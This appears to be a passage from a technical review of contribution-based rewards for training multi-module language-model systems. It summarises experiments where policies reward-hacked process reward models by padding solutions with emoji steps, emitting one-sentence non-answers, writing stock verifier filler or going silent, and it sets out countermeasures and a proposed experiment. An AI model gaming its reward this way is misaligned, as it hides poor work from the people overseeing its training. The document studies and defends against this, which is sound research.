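The closest experimental evidence comes from process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on mathematics problems. Its reward was the sum of the step scores plus a reward for a correct answer. Unnecessary steps also got positive scores, so the model learned to write more of them, eventually including steps of a single word or an emoji. One solution with such steps earned a total of 146. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell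 from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. Rewarding only correct answers raised it to 30.6%.

They tested two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each step's score r_k and caps the result at zero:

$$r_k' = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

An extra step can then never raise the total. *Delta* subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer. In a solution with K steps, the step rewards add up to

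$$(r_1-r_2)+(r_2-r_3)+\dots+(r_{K-2}-r_{K-1})+r_{K-1}=r_1$$

Since r₁ is at most 1, adding steps can't raise the total without limit. Accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both. The remedies therefore mostly reversed the loss in accuracy, and at best did slightly better than rewarding correct answers alone.

Contribution rewards are also differences, but they don't cancel this way because each one subtracts the score of a different ablated solution. We could instead reward each part for the increase in score when we add it to the parts before it. These increases sum to s(full) minus the score of the empty solution, and the policy can't change the empty solution's score. This method requires a reward model that can score unfinished solutions, and each part gets credit only for what it adds to the earlier parts.

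In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) also attribute the exploitation to summing step rewards. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math models on summed rewards, training collapsed at training step 25. The model had learned to write introductory thinking, which scored well, without solving the problem. Valuing each solution by its worst step instead delayed the exploitation until about training step 270, when the model began to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The process reward model scored such replies highly because it judges each step without access to what follows.

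Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable. It also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on five benchmarks from 49.3% to 53.3%. Using verified answers alone gave an average of 48.3%. But verifiers have flaws too. In a run with doubled step rewards, the verifier accepted some long, highly repetitive answers as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

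Changing the reward formula can also reverse the way policies exploit it. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward that gave 40% of the weight to the average step score and 60% to the verdict on the whole solution. Policies learned to split simple operations into many small steps, which raised the share of correct steps. Under another step-level reward, which had no penalty related to the number of steps, they wrote everything as a single step.

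### Filler that earns credit by being there

In a modular system, a part may earn credit for being present, whatever it contains. Suppose the reward model gives a solution 0.8 if it ends with a check and 0.6 if it doesn't. A verifier module that always writes "All steps are consistent" then contributes 0.2. If a real check scores no higher, the reward won't train the module to check anything.

This example is hypothetical, but Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) observed something similar with process reward models in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. One process reward model scored each solution by its worst step, and the policy learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so the reward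 reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to 0%. With a different process reward model, the reward rose above 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%.

To find out how much of that second gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had a language model reword the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246, so rewording removed 0.169 of the total gain of 0.395, or 43%.

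We can reword a single part in the same way and see whether its contribution falls. This won't expose the empty check, because rewording leaves it just as empty. A better test is to replace the check with one written for another problem. If the contribution barely changes, the reward model is rewarding the presence of a check.

Using the stock sentence as the default stand-in would correct the measurement by giving the empty check a contribution of zero. Training would still favor the same outputs, because the default's score is only a baseline. To train a useful verifier module, we need a reward that depends on what it finds. For example, we could plant errors in the other modules' outputs and reward the verifier for catching them.

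### Learned weights that favour the easier term

*DeCoRL* computes the learnable weight α on a module's local reward from two parameters, τ_l and τ_c:

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{\tau_l}}{e^{\tau_l}+e^{\tau_c}}$$

If training adjusts τ_l to raise the module's final reward R_i, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial R_i}{\partial \tau_l} = \alpha(1-\alpha)(L_i - C_i)$$

If the two weights are equal, the local reward is 0.6 and the contribution is 0.2, then the gradient is 0.1 and the weight shifts towards the local reward. As the solutions improve, the sigmoid shrinks the contributions, which widens the gap between the two rewards. The module could end up training almost entirely on how good its output looks by itself. *DeCoRL*'s pairwise loss would instead favour the term with the larger difference between preferred and rejected outputs.

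This drift is also a prediction. Keeping the weight constant, as *DeCoRL* eventually does, prevents the drift. But a policy can still concentrate on whichever term is easier to raise, as the policies in *ScalePRM* did with the step average. If we want to learn the weight, we should fit it to human judgements of held-out solutions instead of to the reward.

SCAR's mixture is safer. Cao and colleagues give weight α to the Shapley values and weight 1 − α to the ordinary final reward. The Shapley values sum to s(full) and the final reward is s(full), so the total is αs(full) + (1 − α)s(full) = s(full) for any α.

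### Redundant parts that stop working

Suppose two modules answer the same problem, and the solution scores 0.9 if at least one is right and 0.1 otherwise. If the second module is right 95% of the time, the first module's answer matters in only 5% of cases. Being right instead of wrong raises its average reward by 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. A length penalty of 0.05 for writing an answer would outweigh this, and the first module would learn to write nothing. The system would then have no backup for problems the second module can't solve.

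Subtraction isn't the cause, since the shared reward creates the same incentive.

One countermeasure is to switch modules off at random during training. If the second module is off half the time, being right raises the first module's average reward by 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.42, far more than the length penalty. Both the problem and this remedy come from the example and still need to be tested in an experiment.

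### Calibration that goes out of date

An audit of the reward model covers only the kinds of solutions that the policy wrote at the time. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that, as training changes the policy, the reward model has to score texts further and further from its training data. This can lead to falling gold scores, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured for complete solutions. It is reasonable to expect the same for ablated solutions.

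An outdated ablated score makes the measurement wrong, but when that score is a baseline, it changes only the noise in training.

The remedy is to repeat the audit on new solutions and retrain the reward model when it fails the audit. Cheng and colleagues likewise recommend retraining the reward model alongside the policy. Zhang adds that a judge's score remains a proxy for a part's causal effect unless we calibrate it against interventions, such as rerunning the system without the part.

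### Warning signs and countermeasures

The average contribution can rise through either better work or exploitation, so we should track s(full) and the ablated scores separately. If contributions rise because ablated scores fall while s(full) stays flat, the solution is becoming more dependent on its parts without getting better.

| Risk | Evidence | Sign to watch | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
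| Overoptimised complete score | Observed | An independent judge's score falls while the reward rises | Stop at the independent score's peak, verify some answers |
| Parts made indispensable, or information withheld | Derived | Ablated scores fall and s(full) doesn't rise | Credits that sum to s(full) |
| Splitting or merging steps | Observed for step-level rewards | The number of parts drifts | A total that doesn't grow with the number of parts |
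| Structural filler | Observed for step-level rewards | Stock text earns as much as real work | Planted errors, verified answers |
| Drifting weights | Derived | The weight moves steadily towards one term | A fixed weight |
| Redundant parts stop working | Derived | A module does worse alone while s(full) holds steady | Switch modules off at random |
| Outdated calibration | Observed for complete solutions | Labellers' choices no longer match the contributions | Repeat the audit, retrain the reward model |

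To show that a policy exploited its reward, we need to see the training reward rise while an independent measure of quality stalls or falls. A drop in benchmark score alone isn't enough. *DeCoRL* credits its phased training with preventing reward hacking because its benchmark score fell from 80.8 to 77.6 without the separate phase, but weaker training could also explain that drop.

Changing the reward during training can make a flaw harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% or 50% of the judge's criteria at each step, using the same selection for all responses to a prompt so that their scores stayed comparable. On science questions, Claude's average score late in training was 57.4% with half the criteria left out and 50.4% with all of them included. The 57.4% average was still 16.4 points below that run's peak, so this method slows overoptimisation but doesn't stop it.

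Using several judges helps only if we combine them carefully. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging the Judges* that training on a plain average of judges' scores was no better than training on the best single judge. Training improved when they gave more weight to confident judges and left out responses on which the judges strongly disagreed. For contribution rewards, the relevant disagreement is about how much the score changes when the part is removed.

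We can also look for likely exploits before training starts by adapting Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure. We sample solutions from the starting policy, find those with high contributions that labellers consider poor, and group them by cause, such as broken references or empty checks. To decide which causes to fix first, we rank them by their frequency multiplied by the extra reward they earn. Blocking one exploit can make another more common, so we should repeat the ranking after each fix.

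## What training experiments show

If the ablated score is a true baseline, a contribution reward can improve training only by reducing noise. Six experiments help show whether this produces better systems. DeCoRL and SCAR used scores from a learned reward model, and the other four used a verifier. DeCoRL, CCPO, and Ben-Gal and Tong's estimators assign credit by subtracting the score of a system with one part missing. SCAR uses Shapley values, and the remaining two experiments compare alternative outputs.

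### Experiments with a learned reward model

*DeCoRL* tests its trained system as a judge of other models' responses. In its two main benchmarks, RM-Bench and RMB, the system picks the better response to a prompt. Its choices are scored against the benchmarks' own labels, not by the reward model used in training. The table compares four versions of the 32-billion-parameter system.

| Version | RM-Bench | RMB | Interpretability |
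|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.8 | 0.757 | 84.0% |
| No contribution reward | 76.1 | 0.721 | 51.9% |
| Joint training only | 77.6 | 0.732 | 72.4% |
| No standard output format | 74.3 | 0.698 | 63.7% |

Removing the contribution reward lowers the RM-Bench score by 4.7 points. Removing the standard output format lowers scores more on both benchmarks, although the paper calls the loss from removing the contribution reward the largest. The paper doesn't report the number of runs or the spread of scores, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

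Even a reliable drop wouldn't show that subtracting the ablated score helps. Without the contribution reward, the first training phase presumably uses only the local reward, which scores each module's output by itself. The comparison therefore changes two things at once: whether the first phase takes the complete solution into account, and whether it subtracts the ablated score. The missing control would keep the local reward and add s(full) without subtracting anything:

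$$R_i = 0.5\,L_i + 0.5\,s(\text{full})$$

If this version also reached 80.8, the subtraction would have added nothing. If it reached only 76.1, the subtraction would deserve all the credit.

The version with joint training only is the nearest substitute. It scored 77.6, higher than the 76.1 of the version with both shared and local rewards. If it ran only the second phase, it trained on the shared reward alone, so the local rewards may have lowered performance, and the contribution rewards may have made up for it. The modules may also have learned little from either reward in the first phase, because a module can't learn which output is better from the loss as printed.

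The interpretability result has another possible explanation. The 84.0% figure is the same as the paper's accuracy at locating errors. If the system used contribution rewards to locate errors, removing those rewards would lower this accuracy even if the modules had learned equally well.

Cao and colleagues trained SCAR on three tasks, with five random seeds for each. GPT-2 wrote positive film reviews, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model summarised Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model followed instructions. They compared SCAR with two other methods, one that gives the whole reward at the end of the response and one that spreads it evenly over the tokens. The table shows average scores on test prompts.

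| Task | Reward at the end | Spread evenly | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Spreading the reward evenly is a useful control because it rewards every token without indicating which ones helped. It achieved about a third of SCAR's gain on film reviews and almost none on summaries, and it lowered the score on instructions. SCAR's advantage therefore doesn't come only from giving rewards more often.

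However, the scores in the table come from the same reward models that trained the systems, so they would also rise under overoptimisation. For two of the tasks, Cao and colleagues had separate language models compare about 1,000 responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries to those from the system trained with the reward at the end 61.2% of the time. On the instruction-following task, GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR's answers 56.3% of the time. With 1,000 comparisons, each percentage is accurate to within about 3 points, not counting differences between training runs. The film reviews had no second judge.

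These percentages suggest that the reward model overestimated the improvement in the summaries. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, SCAR's lead of 2.75 on summaries predicts that a labeller would prefer its summary about 94% of the time, but the separate judge did so only 61% of the time. For instructions, the lead of 0.38 predicts 59%, close to the observed 56%. A noisy judge would also pull the percentage towards 50%, so overoptimisation needn't explain the whole gap on summaries. Still, the training reward alone suggests that SCAR improved the summaries far more than the instruction answers, while the separate judges' results differ by only 5 points.

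### Experiments with a verifier

Li and colleagues trained Thinker-Solver pairs on mathematics problems to compare CCPO with a shared reward. With GRPO, CCPO did better on MATH500 for all four base models, by 1.0 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 of the 500 problems. Results on other benchmarks were less consistent. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher with CCPO for three models, but for the fourth it was 45.0% instead of 57.5%, a difference of five problems. Over all 18 comparisons with GRPO, CCPO did better in 13 and worse in 5.

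With GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits updates by the probability of the whole response, CCPO scored higher than the shared reward in 7 comparisons, lower in 5 and the same in 3. One of the lower scores was on MATH500, where a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model scored 84.4% with CCPO and 87.0% with the shared reward.

Every figure comes from a single training run. An accuracy of 75% on 500 problems has a standard error of 1.9 points. Testing both systems on the same problems makes the comparison more precise, but repeated training could still change the result by a point or two. CCPO also gives the Solver a different reward, so even a real gain might not come from crediting the Thinker.

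C3 produced a much larger gain. Chen and colleagues trained a planner and a solver, both Qwen3-4B, with five seeds per method. C3 reached 82.8% on MATH500. MAGRPO, which gives both agents the team's score relative to the other runs on the same problem, reached 74.5%, a difference of 8.28 points (95% confidence interval 7.48 to 9.08). MAPPO, which uses a learned critic, reached 69.3%. On two easier benchmarks where all the methods scored above 92%, C3 led MAGRPO by less than 0.3 points.

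In that experiment, each message could be at most 512 tokens long. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model scored 88.5% on MATH500 before training, better than C3 did after training with the shorter limit. Much of the gain of 8.28 points may therefore have come from learning to finish within 512 tokens. Training with the longer limit raised accuracy to 88.9% for MAPPO and 89.5% for C3. MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training became unstable and its accuracy fell to 1.9%. Each method had only one trained model at the longer limit, so C3's lead of about half a point is weak evidence.

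C3's gain over MAGRPO also isn't evidence for removing parts. C3's solver writes four solutions to the same plan, so differences between plans don't affect how the solutions compare, whereas each of MAGRPO's eight runs has its own plan. The gain probably comes from this difference in sampling, because when only one agent's output varies, centring the shared reward gives the same update as centring the contribution.

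The best test of a removal signal comes from Ben-Gal and Tong, who recorded their predictions before collecting the data. They first trained the same kind of routed three-agent team as in their noise measurements, with seven seeds per signal. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points with the shared reward, 3.4 with the doubly robust removal estimate and 3.3 with the hybrid signal. All four predictions about training failed. But the test could have missed a moderate effect, because the 95% interval for the difference between the two contribution signals extended about 6 points in each direction.

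They then built teams of nine agents. Three stayed untrained, and the other six were three identical copies of each of two agents. Each of an agent's three copies learned from a different signal: the shared reward, the removal estimate, or a reward given only when the router picked that copy's answer. Comparing copies within a team controls for how well their teammates do. The table shows the average change in accuracy and how many copies collapsed, meaning they ended more than 5 points below where they started.

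| Learning rate | Shared reward | Reward if picked | Removal estimate | Collapsed copies, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 | 0, 0 and 0 of 10 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 | 0, 0 and 0 of 10 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 | 4, 1 and 0 of 10 |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 | 6, 3 and 3 of 6 |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 | −56.0 | −49.7 | 6, 6 and 5 of 6 |

The planned test covered the three lowest learning rates. At those rates, the copy trained with the removal estimate beat the copy trained with the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). Its best learning rate was also twice as high. When each copy used its own best rate, the one with the removal estimate gained 5.5 points more, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 20.0. This is strong evidence that a model learns better with the removal estimate, but the size of the benefit for someone who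 tunes the learning rate is very uncertain.

The removal estimate also beat the reward for being picked in 21 of 30 comparisons, but this could be chance (p = 0.071). The router picked answers uniformly at random, so this simpler reward did not have its usual bias towards getting picked.

The fourth experiment applies the same idea to the successive decisions of a single model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ASCT*, trained Qwen3-4B to plan document searches for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The model makes decisions such as how to phrase the query, which search tool to use, and whether to search again. At each decision, ASCT returns to the same point, runs the alternatives to the end, and subtracts their average value, weighted by the model's probabilities, from the value of the option being scored. This is the aristocrat subtraction, except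 that a search procedure makes the later choices in these runs, so the values may differ from what the model itself would achieve.

The reward was the answer's overlap with a reference answer minus a penalty for the amount of text processed. The best version of ASCT averaged 0.619 on 400 test questions over three seeds. VinePPO, which values each step by having the current model continue from it several times, averaged 0.594. PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, averaged 0.565 with only the final reward, the same as the untrained model. ASCT beat VinePPO with every seed, by 0.010 to 0.035. About 60% of its average lead came from better answers and the rest from searches that processed less text.

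### Whether the comparisons used equal compute

Ablated runs and continuations use compute that could instead go toward more samples with a shared reward. More samples also reduce noise, so a fair comparison gives both methods the same amount of compute.

| Method | Extra work compared with a shared reward | Equal budgets? |
|---|---|---|
| DeCoRL | One more scoring per contribution | Not reported |
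| SCAR | Many scorings of partial responses | Compared by GPU time, one run per method |
| CCPO | A second Solver answer and check for every run | No |
| C3 | None in total, because runs share their beginnings | Same number of finished runs, fewer tokens |
| Ben-Gal and Tong's removal estimate | No additional answers or grades | Yes |
| ASCT | 12 trial runs per evaluated decision | Same number of trials as VinePPO, but not PPO |

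CCPO sampled four joint runs per prompt and four more Solver answers, or 12 messages. With the same number of messages, training with the shared reward could have used six joint runs instead of four, which would reduce the variance of its average update by about a third. This difference in sampling might account for some of CCPO's small gains.

SCAR did better than the competing methods for the same GPU time when it assigned credit to phrases. When it assigned credit to single tokens, it did worse than a method that divides the reward according to the reward model's attention weights. But the measure of success was again the training reward.

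C3 used 120 million training tokens with the longer limit, compared with 192 million for MAPPO and 214 million for MAGRPO. Part of MAGRPO's total comes from its unstable phase, when its responses ran to the length limit. C3 also used fewer tokens in a team of three, with 418 million compared with 616 and 703 million for the other two methods.

ASCT's trial runs used 193 million tokens, half as many as VinePPO's, while PPO needed none. Li, Yang and colleagues price these tokens and calculate that ASCT overtakes PPO once the trained model has answered about 360,000 questions. They don't account for what PPO could have achieved by using the same tokens for further training.

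### Team size and noise

The removal experiments fit the expectation that subtraction becomes more useful as teams grow. Teams of two agents showed small, inconsistent gains, teams of three showed none, and teams of nine showed clear gains. Ben-Gal and Tong also compared pairs of unbiased signals in eight small simulated systems where they could calculate the noise exactly. Learning was faster with the less noisy signal in 36 of 40 comparisons.

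The teams of three and nine also differed in their routers. The teams of three had a learned router, while the teams of nine had one that picked at random, so an agent's own answer determined the shared reward only one time in nine, which made that reward unusually noisy. The random router also kept the removal estimate stable. A team of nine with a good router might benefit less from contribution rewards.

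A shared reward can also be noisy when there is only one agent. ASCT trains a single model, but each search involves at least seven choices that share one final reward, and PPO learned almost nothing from that reward in three rounds of training. The amount of noise depends on how much of the reward's variation comes from something other than the choice we want to credit. In a two-agent team where the final answer mostly depends on the Solver, the shared reward is already fairly informative for the Solver but mostly noise for the Thinker.

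### The missing experiment

None of these six experiments tests whether errors in a learned reward model's ablated scores cancel during training. The verifier experiments avoid such errors, and DeCoRL and SCAR did not vary them.

A direct test could use modules that answer in parallel, which avoids leakage. A learned reward model would provide every training score. The problems should have known answers, but only the final evaluation would use them. Every module would write a new output for each sample of a prompt, and training would centre the rewards without standardising them. Versions of the experiment would differ only in the term subtracted from the complete solution's score.

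| Reward for module i | Predicted effect on what the module learns |
|---|---|
| s(full) | The reference for comparison |
| s(full) − s(without i) | Same average update, probably less noise |
| The same, with one fixed error for all samples of a prompt | No change, because centring removes the error |
| The same, with an error that depends on the other modules' outputs | Same average update, different noise |
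| The same, with an error that depends on module i's output | A different average update, possibly in the wrong direction |

This doesn't require knowing the true ablated scores, since we can add known errors to the reward model's scores. For the last row, we could subtract 0.5 from the ablated score whenever module i's output contains a chosen harmless phrase. The module should then learn to write the phrase, because it increases the contribution without improving the solution.

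Two comparisons would fill the gaps in the existing experiments. One would give the shared reward enough extra samples to match the compute spent on ablated scores. The other would compare a local reward plus s(full) with a local reward plus the contribution, the control DeCoRL lacks. Both should include small and large teams with the same kind of router or composition rule, so that only team size changes.

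Quality should be measured by accuracy on new problems, and by blind human comparisons for anything the answer check misses. Each version needs its own learning rate, chosen on separate problems, because the nine-agent experiment shows how much that choice can affect the result. The number of runs should be based on a pilot, because uncertainty varies between experiments. Chen and colleagues had an interval of ±0.8 points with five seeds, while Ben-Gal and Tong had one of about ±6 points with seven.

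The same experiment could test whether contributions measure how much each module matters. After training, we would switch off each module in turn, record how far accuracy falls, and compare the ranking by accuracy drop with the ranking by average contribution. Suppose we had added 0.5 to one module's ablated score on every sample. That module should learn exactly what it would have learned without the error, but its measured contribution would be 0.5 too low, which could move it from the top of the contribution ranking to the bottom.
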